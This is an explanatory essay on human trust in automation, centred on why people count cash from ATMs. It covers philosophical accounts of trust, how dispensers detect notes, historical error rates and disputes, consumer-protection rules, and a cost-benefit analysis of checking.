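# Why People Count Cash from a Cash Machine: Human Trust in Machines and Automation

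## What is trust in a machine, and does checking it show distrust?

Cash machines (ATMs) pay out banknotes from a customer's account without a bank clerk. They are among the most familiar forms of automation, meaning technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process in place of a person. Other forms include autopilots, factory controllers, medical alarms and some weapons. In 1975 the engineer Thomas Sheridan proposed that trust might shape how people deal with automation, much as it shapes how they deal with each other. Researchers in psychology, philosophy and human factors (the study of how people work with technology) have since tried to work out what this trust is and when machines deserve it.

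A customer asks a cash machine for €200 and counts the notes before walking away. The customer relies on the machine to do a job that a clerk would otherwise do, and checks it by comparing what it paid out with independent evidence, here a count by hand. A bystander can see reliance and checking because they are behaviour. Whether the customer trusts the machine is harder to tell, because trust is an attitude and people with the same attitude can behave differently.

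### Trust as an attitude

Lee and See, two engineers at the University of Iowa, reviewed research on trust between people and applied it to machines in *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. A cash withdrawal meets both conditions because the customer cannot watch the machine count the notes and may lose money if it counts wrongly.

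Some other researchers define trust as an expectation about what another party will do, or as a willingness to be vulnerable to that party. A few equate it with the act of relying on the party, or with the vulnerable position this puts a person in. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, defines it as a propensity to use automation despite vulnerability and unpredictability, which researchers can measure by people's stated intentions or by whether they use the machine. If use is the measure, everyone who withdraws cash from a machine counts as trusting it, including people who have no other way to get money.

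To keep these ideas apart, Lee and See borrow a sequence from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs form the basis of an attitude, the attitude helps to shape an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. The customer believes that the machine has always paid correctly (belief), feels confident that it will do so today (attitude, which is trust), decides to withdraw €200 (intention) and puts in the card (behaviour). Besides trust, the intention depends on how busy people are, how much risk they see and how confident they are of doing the job themselves.

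Because of these other influences, a person can rely on something without trusting it, usually for lack of an alternative. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), gives the example of shoppers who keep buying food from the local shop after someone has poisoned goods on its shelves. They still have to eat, but they now buy with suspicion. A traveller who reaches a small town at night and finds only one battered cash machine is in a similar but less serious position.

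People may also trust a machine and not use it. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automatic system and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on, or who find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Similarly, a customer who fully trusts a nearby cash machine may borrow €20 from a friend because a taxi is waiting or the queue is long. Lee and See also cite a study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to reject the automated aids.

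The sequence is also a loop, because people revise their beliefs about a machine as they use it, though how much they learn depends on whether they check its output. People tend to monitor a machine less when they trust it more, so their trust can keep growing while occasional faults go unnoticed. A customer who has made many withdrawals without ever counting the notes has only weak evidence that the amounts were correct.

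### What trust rests on

Lee and See divide the grounds for trusting a machine into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and has done, and how reliably. For a cash machine, this is its record of paying the right sum. Process is how the machine works and whether its methods suit the task. A customer who knows something about how the machine separates and counts notes can trust it on this basis, though few know much about that. Purpose is what the designers built the machine for and whether people are using it for that. The customer knows that the bank installed the machine to pay account holders what they ask for.

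These grounds correspond roughly to the ability, integrity and benevolence that people look for in each other. The match is weakest for purpose, because a machine has no intentions. Any good intentions a customer sees in it belong to the people who designed it and the bank that runs it.

The psychologist Bonnie Muir expected trust in automation to begin with performance and end in something like faith, as trust between people often does. Muir and Neville Moray later found that operators who had read a description of what the automation was for developed faith in it before they developed a sense of its predictability. Lee and See conclude that trust develops from whatever information is available. Someone using a cash machine for the first time has no experience of how it performs, but knows what it is for and whose name is on it.

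Trust based on several grounds tends to be steadier than trust based on one. Counting the notes mainly checks one of these grounds, the machine's performance, and only for a single payout. A customer can be quite sure that the bank means to pay in full and still want to know whether the machine did so this time.

How much a person trusts a machine is separate from whether that amount of trust is right. The table lists the terms Lee and See use for this, with an example of each. The cash machine figures are invented.

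| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | The match between a person's trust and the machine's capability | A customer who expects an error every month from a machine that has made one in ten years trusts it too little. |
| Resolution | How finely a person's trust separates better machines from worse ones | A customer has poor resolution who trusts a machine with one error in a hundred payouts almost as much as a machine with one in a million. |
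| Functional specificity | How far trust attaches to particular functions instead of the whole system | A customer trusts the machine to count notes but not to read a worn card. |
| Misuse | Relying on automation where it is not good enough | The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left navigation to a faulty system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. |
| Disuse | Rejecting automation where it is good enough | Some paper mill operators refused to use automatic controllers that could have helped them. |

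Trust can also be specific in time, changing with the machine's current condition. For example, a customer might count the notes after hearing that the machine underpaid someone that morning, then stop counting once an engineer has repaired it.

If a machine pays out the wrong amount once in ten thousand withdrawals, a customer whose trust is well calibrated will trust it a great deal but still think an error possible. Counting the notes is consistent with Lee and See's definition, but several philosophers think that trust and checking are in tension.

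### Baier: good will and vigilance

Checking on another person can conflict with trusting them. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes someone who supposedly trusts another person to drive straight home after work but secretly follows them the whole way to make sure. Most people would say the follower does not trust the driver.

On Baier's account, to trust someone is to depend on that person's good will and accept the risk that it will fail. Depending on someone's habits, fears or self-interest is mere reliance. The difference shows when the person lets us down, because only trust can be betrayed. The philosopher Immanuel Kant kept such regular hours that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them.

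On this account, a customer can rely on a cash machine but cannot trust it, because the machine has neither good will nor ill will. Counting the notes therefore does not show distrust of the machine. Karen Jones, another philosopher in this tradition, also holds that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents.

The customer might still trust the people who run the bank, but counting the cash seems harder to reconcile with that kind of trust. In the lectures *Trust* (1991), Baier called trust an alternative to vigilance and said that to trust is, among other things, to delay the accounting for a while. A customer who counts the money in front of the machine does the accounting immediately. A note in Baier's *The Possibility of Sustaining Trust* (1994) also describes trusting as a willingness not to control and monitor the trusted.

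The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes precautions that make a betrayal less likely from those that limit the damage if one occurs. Parents who lend a teenager the car can buy extra insurance and still trust the teenager, but parents who follow the car plausibly do not. Counting the cash is closer to buying insurance, because it happens too late to make the payout more accurate but allows the customer to complain promptly. Unlike buying insurance, however, counting also shows the customer whether the bank has paid in full.

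Baier thought that some checking was compatible with trust. *Baier's Hume* summarises her view that trust can go wrong when it shrinks into constant checking and testing, and also when people refuse to check at all for fear of giving offence. Counting the cash once, quickly, falls well short of constant checking.

### Hawley: commitment and the missing middle

Katherine Hawley accepted that trust is more than reliance. Baier had explained the difference by good will, and Hawley explained it by commitment. Hawley also defined distrust separately, and Tallant (2017) sets out both definitions in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*. To trust people to do something is to believe they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. To distrust them is to believe they have that commitment but not rely on them to meet it.

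Neither trust nor distrust applies where there is no commitment. A University of St Andrews page about Hawley's work gives the example of a table. Nobody relies on a table to tell the time, yet it would be strange to say that people distrust it. Distrust is therefore more than the absence of trust, since a person can neither trust nor distrust something.

The cash machine belongs in this third state because, like a shelf that holds up books, it has made no commitment. The bank has committed to pay out what it takes from the account. Even so, Hawley might have hesitated to speak of trust in the bank. Bennett (2023) reports in *Trusting groups* that Hawley was sceptical about trust in groups, mainly because the distinction between trust and reliance does not apply to them.

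Hawley took relying on someone to mean acting on the supposition that they will do the thing in question. The customer acted on the supposition that the bank would pay in full when asking for the money, but stopped acting on it while counting the notes. If people can trust a bank, the definitions, read strictly, would imply that the customer trusts the bank when entering the amount and distrusts it half a minute later, although the customer's opinion of the bank has not changed.

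In one of Tallant's cases against Hawley's account, a shopper knows that an online retailer has promised to deliver by Christmas and is sure that it will, but buys from a local store to support the local economy. The shopper recognises the retailer's commitment and does not rely on it, but clearly does not distrust the retailer. Tallant therefore adds that distrust requires the person to hold back because of reservations about whether the other party can be relied on. Joshua Kelsall goes further and removes reliance from the account of trust, but keeps commitment.

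Under Tallant's condition, whether counting shows distrust depends on why the customer counts. Someone who counts the notes to divide them between two envelopes does not distrust the bank, but someone who counts because the bank underpaid them last month and would not admit it does. Many customers will fall between these cases, because anyone who counts to check the amount must think an error is possible. Tallant does not say how serious a reservation must be to amount to distrust, but it would be odd if knowing that a machine is slightly imperfect were enough.

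### Nguyen: trust as not asking

C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) that people can trust things other than agents, such as a rope, a phone or the ground. To trust something in this sense is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do its job. People who trust the ground walk on it while thinking of other things. In a muddy field full of holes, they test each step because they still rely on the ground but do not trust it.

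The attitude Nguyen describes has two layers: a disposition to accept immediately that something will work, and a disposition to deflect questions about that acceptance. Climbers show how this attitude develops. Beginners may know that modern ropes do not break in ordinary use and still worry about the rope halfway up a wall. One training method has them fall on purpose, repeatedly, until being caught by the rope becomes boring. They already had good evidence that the rope would hold, but the training lets them stop thinking about it. This is useful because their attention is limited, and they can give more of it to the climb.

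Nguyen also considers Baier's test of betrayal. After earthquakes, people speak of betrayal by the ground, which Nguyen explains by how closely they had built its stability into everything they did. A collapsing bookshelf is merely annoying. By this standard, a cash machine is probably closer to the bookshelf, since most people use it for a minute at a time. Nguyen uses the case of an old climbing rope to answer the objection that anger at a faulty device is really anger at its makers. The climber wants to know whether this rope is still sound after years of use, whatever the manufacturer intended. Customers can ask the same about a particular cash machine. *Hinge trust* (Coliva, 2025) likewise extends trust to objects and surroundings, treating it as a basic stance that people need before they can form justified beliefs.

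Of the three accounts, Nguyen's gives the strongest reason to say that a customer who counts the cash does not trust the machine. It allows general doubts. A scientist who studies the failings of human memory still trusts her own memory, provided she acts on what she remembers without questioning it. But trust in Nguyen's sense excludes questions about a particular payout, so a customer who counts every time does not have an unquestioning attitude towards the sum the machine pays.

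A customer who counts the cash does not necessarily distrust the machine. Nguyen keeps Hawley's three states, which are trust, distrust and a neutral state between them, and defines distrust as an actively questioning attitude. In the neutral state, a person has no settled tendency either to question or not to question. Someone who counts only large withdrawals, or only at unfamiliar machines, may be in that state. Someone who trusts the machine can also count occasionally, because a disposition can persist when something briefly overrides it. Trust in Nguyen's sense is also usually limited to particular functions, so a customer can question the number of notes and never think to ask whether they are genuine or whether the machine has charged the right account.

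The customer who counts every time out of habit, without worry, is a harder case for Nguyen because the check lacks the suspicious attention that Nguyen associates with distrust. Nguyen could reply that a habit of checking is still a habit of questioning, but that seems a stretch for someone who counts notes while talking to a friend and would be astonished to find one missing. Nguyen also presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust among several. This customer may lack it and still have trust in Lee and See's sense, which is confidence that the machine will pay what it should. Counting alone is therefore poor evidence of distrust, and an observer would need to know why the customer was counting.

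### One scale or two

Researchers who measure trust with questionnaires face the same question, because they must decide whether to treat distrust as a low trust score or measure it separately.

Lee and See use a single scale, plotting a person's trust against the machine's capability, and call it distrust when trust falls short of that capability. This is practical because one line separates too much trust, which can lead to misuse, from too little, which can lead to disuse. It also gives "distrust" a special meaning, since a customer with a low opinion of a machine that does pay out wrongly is well calibrated and so does not distrust it in this sense.

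Other researchers suspect that trust and distrust vary independently. Sheridan cites a study in which Joseph Lyons and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers tend to rise and fall together. If distrust were just low trust, answers about one should rise as answers about the other fall. Lyons and colleagues concluded that the two might instead be separate dimensions. The evidence is tentative, and such a split can also appear because people respond differently to positively and negatively worded questions.

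There is still a good reason to ask about both trust and distrust. On a single scale, a first-time user with no opinion and a regular user with mixed feelings could both score in the middle. On two separate scales, the first-time user would score low on both, while the regular user, who admires the machine's record but suspects the bank of hiding its errors, would score high on both.

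## Why do people count the cash from a cash machine?

An obvious reason to count the cash is that the machine may have paid the wrong amount, although it counts the notes before dispensing them.

### How the machine counts

The Texas company Docutel installed its first cash machine at a New York bank in 1969. According to Invention & Technology's *Dollars Ex Machina*, small suction cups peeled notes one at a time from a cassette (a removable box of notes) and laid them on a conveyor belt, which carried them past a light sensor. Too little light meant the machine had picked up more than one note, so it dropped them into a separate bin and started over. Too much light meant it had picked up nothing. Otherwise, the note went to the customer. Later machines work in much the same way, though many use rubber rollers or belts instead of suction.

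A folded note is as thick in places as two notes, so they are hard to tell apart by thickness alone. *Method of and system for detecting bill status*, a 1984 patent from the manufacturer Diebold (Google Patents), describes a system that also measures length. Rollers measure the thickness every 3.5 milliseconds as the note passes. A computer then calculates two lengths as percentages of a standard note's length: S, over which the thickness is at least that of one note, and D, over which it is at least that of two.

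One flat note gives S = 100% and D = 0%. Folding back 40% of the note lowers S to 60% and raises D to 40%, so S + D is still 100%. Two notes add up to 200%, whether they lie exactly on top of each other (100% + 100%) or overlap by 40% (160% + 40%). The machine therefore treats a total of 100% as one note and 200% as two, and diverts anything else as suspicious. It pays out a pair, counting it as two notes, unless only one more note is due. It diverts three or more notes that arrive together.

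*Cash dispensing apparatus (ATM) and method for separating rejected bank notes* (Flood, 1997), a patent for the manufacturer NCR, describes a dispenser that assembles the whole payout before the customer can touch it. If a detector senses two notes stuck together, belts carry the entire bundle back into a "purge bin" and the machine picks the full amount again. Notes that a customer leaves in the slot for too long go into the same bin. The machine also keeps a journal of each request and whether the cash was paid out or purged.

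These designs catch most of the faults a customer might imagine, such as notes that stick together, a failed attempt to pick up a note, or a jam.

### What the sensors miss

The sensors in these designs measure how thick, long or opaque a note is, but not its value. The machine counts every note from the £20 cassette as £20. If staff fill that cassette with notes of another value, each one passes the test, and the customer gets the wrong amount of money even though the number of notes is correct.

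In April 2003, someone loaded $50 notes into the $20 cassette of an ANZ machine in Newmarket, New Zealand. ATM Marketplace (2003) reported that customers who asked for $800 received $2,000, while their statements showed $800. A customer who checked only the number of notes would have found the correct number, 40.

Similar mistakes have happened elsewhere. NDTV's *People cash in as ATM in UK pays out double by mistake* reports that an employee in London put £20 notes in a £10 tray. Finextra's *Customers cash in on double your money ATM* attributes the loading error in Hull to a contractor, and Finextra's *Clydesdale Bank ATM glitch sees users double their money* reports that another contractor loaded a Scottish machine's cassettes in the wrong order.

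News reports of cash machine errors mostly concern machines that pay out too much, probably because crowds gather at them. Machines also pay out too little. Island FM reported in *Faulty cashpoint leaves islanders short changed* that a customer in Jersey asked a NatWest machine for £40 and received two £10 notes. NatWest called it an isolated case.

Some cash machines can recognise notes. Hitachi (2002) describes a model that reuses deposited notes for withdrawals and has a bill validator, so it has the means to detect a note of the wrong value. But machines still sometimes pay out the wrong amount. In May 2026 a machine in Vasai, India, paid ₹500 to a customer who asked for ₹100 and ₹2,000 to one who asked for ₹400, according to LatestLY's *ATM Glitch in Vasai Viral Video*. Loading ₹500 notes into the ₹100 cassette could explain both amounts, but the bank had not confirmed a cause and investigators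 were also considering a software fault.

### How often something goes wrong

The best-known British error rates come from a legal dispute. In June 1992 the minister responsible for bank regulation said that errors affected at most two cash machine transactions a day, out of three million. Under pressure from the litigation, the official figure rose to 1 in 250,000, then 1 in 100,000 and then 1 in 34,000, which would be nearly 90 errors a day.

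The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson thought even an error rate of 1 in 34,000 was too low. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, he guessed that the true rate was about 1 in 10,000, because branch staff turned away customers who complained and many people would not notice a single wrong debit. Someone who uses a cash machine once a week for 50 years makes 2,600 transactions. About one such customer in four would experience an error at Anderson's rate, compared with about one in 13 at the lower rate.

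These figures cover errors anywhere in the system, not just miscounted notes. They include debits that a bank's computers duplicated or posted to the wrong account, which counting the cash would not reveal. Short payouts must be rarer than errors of all kinds, but nobody seems to have published how much rarer, or a newer rate for either. The 1990s figures are also a weak guide to machines built since. Operators compare the cash left in their machines with the transaction records, so they could presumably produce a better estimate.

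The dispute behind the figures was about "phantom withdrawals", debits for cash that customers said they had never taken out. British banks replied that their systems were never at fault and that the customers were lying or mistaken, or must have been robbed by friends or relatives. In 1992 hundreds of customers sued jointly in the High Court in London and hired Anderson as an expert. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, and studied statements from people who had lost money.

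Anderson concluded that most frauds came from poor implementation and management, and few from clever attacks on the codes. The banks argued that a computer fault would scatter disputed withdrawals around the country, and that since most took place near the customer's home or work, the customer must have been careless with the card. Anderson pointed out that theft by branch staff would produce the same pattern. He estimated that a bank with 50,000 employees that issued cards and PINs through its branches could expect about two such thefts every working day. In one case, a contractor lent a bank a laptop to set up an encryption key, secretly recorded the key and later used it to recover the bank's PIN key. A criminal with the PIN key could have forged a card for any account.

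Anderson was working for one side, and his rates for theft and error are estimates. But the official figure had risen more than fortyfold in a short time, which gave customers a good reason to doubt what banks said about their machines. This was a weaker reason to count their notes, since counting them would not reveal withdrawals made by someone else.

### Who bears the loss

At the time, American customers were better protected than British ones. A US court had believed a customer who denied making a withdrawal over the bank's experts, and the Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed transactions unless they could prove that the customer had committed fraud. Anderson reports that false claims cost the average US bank only about $15,000 a year, and that the rule encouraged banks to invest in security. British customers had to show that the system had failed, although the bank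 held nearly all the evidence.

The American rule is now part of Regulation E. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors* lists receiving an incorrect amount from an electronic terminal as an error that a bank must investigate. The customer has 60 days to report the error after the bank sends the first statement showing it. The bank then has 10 business days to decide, or 45 calendar days if it provisionally credits the disputed amount.

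Benton (2025), in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*, gives the example of a customer who withdraws $100 and receives $20. A bank cannot reject such a claim without a reasonable investigation. Benton says the law puts the burden of proof on the bank when the customer denies having authorised a transfer. A customer who receives too little has authorised the withdrawal, so it is less clear who bears the burden of proof.

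British law has changed considerably since 1992. Regulation 75 of the Payment Services Regulations 2017 applies both to customers who deny authorising a payment and to those who say that a payment went wrong. In both cases, the bank must prove that it recorded the payment accurately and that no technical breakdown or other deficiency in its service affected it. On paper, this protects a British customer who receives too little cash at least as well as Regulation E protects an American one.

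Decisions by the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free alternative to the courts, show that proof is still difficult in practice. In *DRN-4717393*, from 2024, a customer had asked for £100 and taken hold of two £20 notes when the machine pulled back the rest. Danske Bank relied on the journal, which showed a normal payout, and on a later check in which the machine balanced. The ombudsman ordered a refund because the journal showed only what the computer had logged, and the purge bin had contained £150 that the bank could not explain. The customer's claim for only £60 also helped, since someone trying to cheat the bank would probably have claimed the full £100.

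Sometimes the customer's bank does not have the machine's records. *Charges for Cash*, from LINK, the network that connects British cash machines, advises customers to give their own bank the place, date, time and amount so the bank can contact the machine's operator. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5996630* (2026), a customer said that a machine had taken back £240 of a £250 withdrawal. Santander repeated the operator's assurance that the machine had balanced, but when the ombudsman insisted on seeing the records, they showed a surplus of £160. The surplus did not match the missing £240, and other customers had already made successful claims against it, but the ombudsman thought it enough to order a refund.

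Other customers lose their complaints. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5766901*, a man said he had withdrawn £10 but saw from his balance that the bank had debited £500. The machine's journal listed 27 notes worth £500, and the machine was later £20 short. If he had been right, it should have had a large surplus. The ombudsman rejected the claim. In *DRN-5602553*, Rippengale (2025) rejected another because the machine had more likely than not paid out properly, but accepted that the customer might have lost out in some way.

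A customer who gets home and finds nine notes instead of ten has a weaker case than most. The machine's journal will probably show a full payout, nothing connects the notes in the wallet with that withdrawal, and the customer could have dropped or spent one on the way. The bank may not be able to work out what each person received either. ATM Marketplace reported that after a Barclays machine in the English village of Wooler overpaid its users, the bank knew who had withdrawn money but not who had received too much, and let them all keep the extra money. The purge bin may not help, because it holds rejected and uncollected notes together. Flood proposed that the machine drop a numbered sheet of paper into the bin after each batch, so that staff could match the notes to a transaction.

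Customers who count their cash at the machine can collect evidence that they couldn't get later, even though the legal deadline for a complaint may be weeks away. The count itself proves nothing to the bank. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5897308*, from 2025, a customer received no money from a Post Office machine. He tried again a minute later and obtained a signed and stamped note saying that the machine had been having problems that day. The ombudsman gave weight to both the second attempt and the note, and ordered a refund. The Free Press Journal's *Nalasopara Man Claims Hitachi ATM Dispensed ₹3600 Instead Of ₹4000* describes an Indian customer who counted his cash in 2026, found ₹400 missing, and counted it again in front of the security camera while filming with his phone.

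### Who counts, and who stays away

According to Invention & Technology, early users of cash machines commonly counted their cash every time. The article compares the machines with the photocopiers of the day, which regularly skipped pages and produced blank sheets. By the time it was written, about thirty years after the first machines appeared, many customers no longer counted. This is a journalist's account without figures.

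Other recollections loosely fit this explanation. The historian Bernardo Batiz-Lazo told Sweet (2017), in *The ATM at 50*, that early users often looked at their balance before and after a withdrawal to see whether it had registered, though this checked the bank's records rather than the notes. Smithsonian magazine's *The ATM is Dead. Long Live the ATM!* describes the first machines as prone to breakdowns and quotes a Detroit artist who told a newspaper in 1977 that she was suspicious of them, partly because they had swallowed her friends' cards. Donald Wetzel, who led the development of Docutel's machine, remembered printers that left out a digit, so that the bank could not tell who had withdrawn the money. But when Docutel put mock-ups in bank lobbies, most customers said they would have tried a real machine.

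No survey or observational study appears to have measured how many people count their cash today, or how many did in the 1970s. The remaining evidence is anecdotal and mixed. The man in Nalasopara counted his cash, but after a British machine paid out toy banknotes, a friend of the customer asked, in a report on ATM Marketplace, who looks closely at notes from a high street cash machine.

Researchers have paid much more attention to who uses the machines. *Technology And Older Adults* (Smither and Braun, 1995) compared older people who used cash machines with others who did not. The users had better mechanical reasoning skills, and the nonusers had more negative attitudes to the machines. Nonusers who had tried a machine at least once viewed the machines more favourably than those who never had. Trying one may have reassured them, but people who disliked the machines less may also have been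 more willing to try one.

*A Survey of Automatic Teller Machine Usage across the Adult Life Span* (Rogers, Cabrera and colleagues, 1996) extended the question to adults of all ages. *An analysis of automatic teller machine usage by older adults*, which Rogers also worked on, used telephone interviews and then structured individual interviews to find out what problems people had with the machines and what training they needed. Tarakanov-Plax's *Use and non-use of Automatic Teller Machines by older people in Israel* collected similar data from people over 65 and compared them with the American results. People can avoid a machine because they find it hard to use, which has little to do with whether it pays out the right sum.

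In a later survey, Mercator Advisory Group questioned 3,006 US adults online in late 2019. PaymentsJournal's *Gender age matter with ATM usage* reports that 63% of those aged 55 or over preferred a bank teller, while 31% of those aged 18 to 34 used one. Customers were more likely to want a teller to deposit a $1,000 cheque than a $50 one. PaymentsJournal's *What you need to know about ATM usage*, on another Mercator survey, reports that people who avoid depositing at machines distrust them and like a teller's personal touch.

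Refusing to use a machine is different from checking it, and none of these surveys reports how many users count their cash. Customers can count withdrawn cash at once, but after depositing a cheque they must wait for the bank to record it. The findings on deposits suggest that some people may accept withdrawals more readily than deposits for this reason, though the surveys did not test it.

### Which explanation fits best

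People might count the cash because they doubt the machine, because they doubt the bank or whoever loaded the notes, or because they always counted what a human teller gave them. They might also count because it is easy, or because it will be hard to complain later. Each reason would affect people's behaviour differently.

| Main reason for counting | What an observer should find |
|---|---|
| Doubt about the machine | People count more at old or unfamiliar machines, and after a machine has jammed. |
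| Doubt about the bank or the loader | People look at the value of each note as well as the number, and count more at machines run by banks they think badly of. |
| Habit from human tellers | People who spent years dealing with tellers count more, whatever error rate they expect. |
| Ease of the check | People count four notes more often than twenty notes worth the same amount. |
| Last good chance to complain | People count before they leave, and count less if the bank promises to refund any shortfall without proof. |

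The reported decline in counting, even if the journalist was right about it, does not show that early users counted because they doubted the machine. Counting would have declined if experience had reassured them, but also if people who grew up with tellers were gradually replaced by people who did not, or if customers became less willing to handle cash in the street.

Doubt about the person who loads the machine fits the known errors best, since most of the incidents with a known cause came from someone filling a cassette wrongly. But people with this doubt would check the denominations, because a quick count of the notes would miss the mistake. The phantom withdrawal disputes gave people good reason to doubt the bank, but the sensible response was to read the statement.

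Ease is only part of the explanation, because people do not do everything that is easy. Counting takes a few seconds and a missing note might be worth €50, so even a very small doubt could be enough to prompt it. Whether counting is worth the time depends on the error rate and the chance of getting the money back. People count at the machine because complaining later is harder. Even customers who know nothing about Regulation E or purge bins can see that a complaint made on the spot is more convincing than one made the next day.

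The most likely explanation for counting today is therefore that people have a slight doubt, checking takes little effort, and they feel they must check immediately or lose the chance. Real suspicion of the machine probably played a larger part in the early years. This is a judgement based on people's incentives, since nobody seems to have asked customers why they count. Habit is the hardest alternative to rule out, because someone who counts from habit may give any of the other reasons when asked.

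Banks could test much of this cheaply. A machine could pay €200 in four notes to some customers and in twenty to others, chosen at random, while its security camera recorded who counted. Some machines could display a promise to refund any shortfall, and others a notice that the value of each note had been verified. If the promise reduced counting and the notice did not, customers were probably more worried about getting their money back than about the machine's accuracy. Researchers would also need to watch the same people at a teller's window, because those who count just as carefully there are probably following a habit that has little to do with machines.

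## When is a check worth its cost?

Counting the notes takes a few seconds and usually finds nothing wrong. Whether it is worth doing depends on the chance that the machine has made an error (p), the loss if it has (L), the chance that the check catches the error and leads to recovery of the loss (d), and the cost of the check (c). Someone who makes N checks will meet about N × p errors and recover L in a fraction d of them, at a total cost of N × c. Dividing by N gives the rule for a single check, which pays when

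p × L × d > c

People can easily overestimate d, because noticing an error does not correct it. McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2013), in *Understanding human management of automation errors*, divide the job into detecting, understanding and correcting errors. A customer has to notice that a note is missing, realise that the machine kept it, and persuade the bank to pay. If the chances of these are 90%, 90% and 60%, d is about one half. The calculation excludes money that the customer would have got back without counting.

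### Counting a $20 note

The table applies the rule to an ordinary withdrawal.

| Quantity | Assumed value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| p | 1 in 34,000 | The highest official British rate from the 1990s, which covers errors of every kind |
| L | $20 | One missing note |
| d | 1/2 | A guess |
| c | 2.8 cents | Five seconds of the customer's time at $20 an hour |

On these assumptions, counting gains $20 × 1/2 ÷ 34,000, or about 0.03 cents, and costs more than 90 times as much. Even at Ross Anderson's guess of one error in 10,000 transactions, the gain would be 0.1 cents. Counting breaks even when p equals c ÷ (L × d), or 1 in 360. At that rate, a weekly user would be $20 short about once every seven years.

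The break-even rate falls as the possible loss grows, from 1 in 1,800 for a $100 shortfall to 1 in 9,000 for $500. If the true rate is 1 in 34,000, a five-second count is worth the time only if the possible shortfall is at least about $1,900.

However, a larger withdrawal does not always mean a larger shortfall. Someone who withdraws $800 in $20 notes has 40 notes to count. If that takes 20 seconds and the likely error is still one missing note, counting is worth the time only if the machine makes that error more than once in 90 withdrawals. But if someone has loaded $10 notes into the $20 cassette, the customer is $400 short, and a one-second look at the value of the notes would reveal it. That look is worth the time if the mistake happens more than once in 36,000 withdrawals. For large withdrawals, checking the value of the notes is therefore a much better use of time than counting them,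 though nobody has published how often this loading mistake happens.

Some customers have good reasons to use other figures. Someone who is waiting for a receipt anyway loses no time by spending five seconds on a count, and $20 is a serious loss to someone who has set it aside for the week's food. The rule also leaves out the benefit to other people, since a customer who reports a wrongly loaded cassette may save the next fifty from the same loss.

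### What a flawless record proves

A customer who doubts the official figures might prefer to rely on personal experience. Suppose that every withdrawal has the same chance p of a short payout, whatever happened on the previous ones. The chance of n correct payouts in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is reasonably compatible with such a record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

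Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the error rate after n trials without an error is 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, n trials in a row without an error would happen less than one time in twenty.

It takes about 1,080 flawless withdrawals, or some 20 years of weekly use, to bring the bound down to 1 in 360. Reaching 1 in 34,000 would take 102,000 withdrawals, or nearly 2,000 years. A withdrawal counts toward the total only if the customer would have noticed a shortfall, so years of putting the notes straight into a wallet add little.

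The rule also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful for cash machines. A wrongly loaded cassette affects every customer who receives notes from it until someone corrects the mistake. Ten correct payouts on the same afternoon are therefore not much better evidence than one. Similarly, the Royal Society of Chemistry (2010) notes that when a quantity changes slowly, readings taken close together effectively repeat one measurement and add little information.

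Someone who stops counting before the 1,080th withdrawal is relying on more than their own experience. Other people's experience is the largest source of evidence. British cash machines handled three million transactions a day in 1992, which is more than 102,000 an hour. But those transactions are evidence about short payouts only if some customers count their notes and complain, and if the banks record the complaints honestly.

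Customers may also rely on the bank's incentives, since a bank that has to repay every shortfall has a reason to prevent them. Visible precautions are a poor guide to how strong those incentives are. In *Liability and Computer Security*, Anderson found that British banks protected PINs with special hardware, while most US banks used only software, although they bore more of the disputed losses. He concluded that the hardware served mainly to help British banks fight claims. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier suggestion that liability had encouraged US banks to invest in security.

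The law can compensate customers who know that the machine has underpaid them, but those who never count their cash may not find out.

### What a check teaches

A check can be worth making even when the money it might recover today is worth less than the time and effort it takes, because it also helps the customer decide what to do next time.

Suppose a customer has just moved to a new town and expects to make 500 more withdrawals from the local machine after today's. She thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the machine is bad, meaning it pays $20 too little one time in twenty, and that otherwise it is practically perfect. Her chance of a shortfall today is 1 in 2,000, so counting would recover 0.5 cents on average, well below its cost of 2.8 cents. But if she found a shortfall, she would switch to another machine and avoid losing about $500 over the following years. A 1 in 2,000 chance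 of saving $500 is worth 25 cents, so she should count.

Each correct payout makes it less likely that the machine is bad. After 42 in a row, she should put the chance at about 1 in 850, and one more count is then worth slightly less than the effort it takes. The numbers are invented, but they show why counting can make sense for a new user and not for a long-time user. A traveller with the same suspicion who will never use the machine again should not bother to count, because there will be no later withdrawals where the result could help.

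An old record also loses value when conditions change. If the bank installs a new dispenser or hires a new contractor to load the notes, a customer who stopped counting years ago has some reason to start again for a while.

People may learn from experience more slowly than they should. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers fixed the system's accuracy on each task and compared people's estimates of it with those given by Bayes' rule. This rule is the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Participants moved their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule prescribes.

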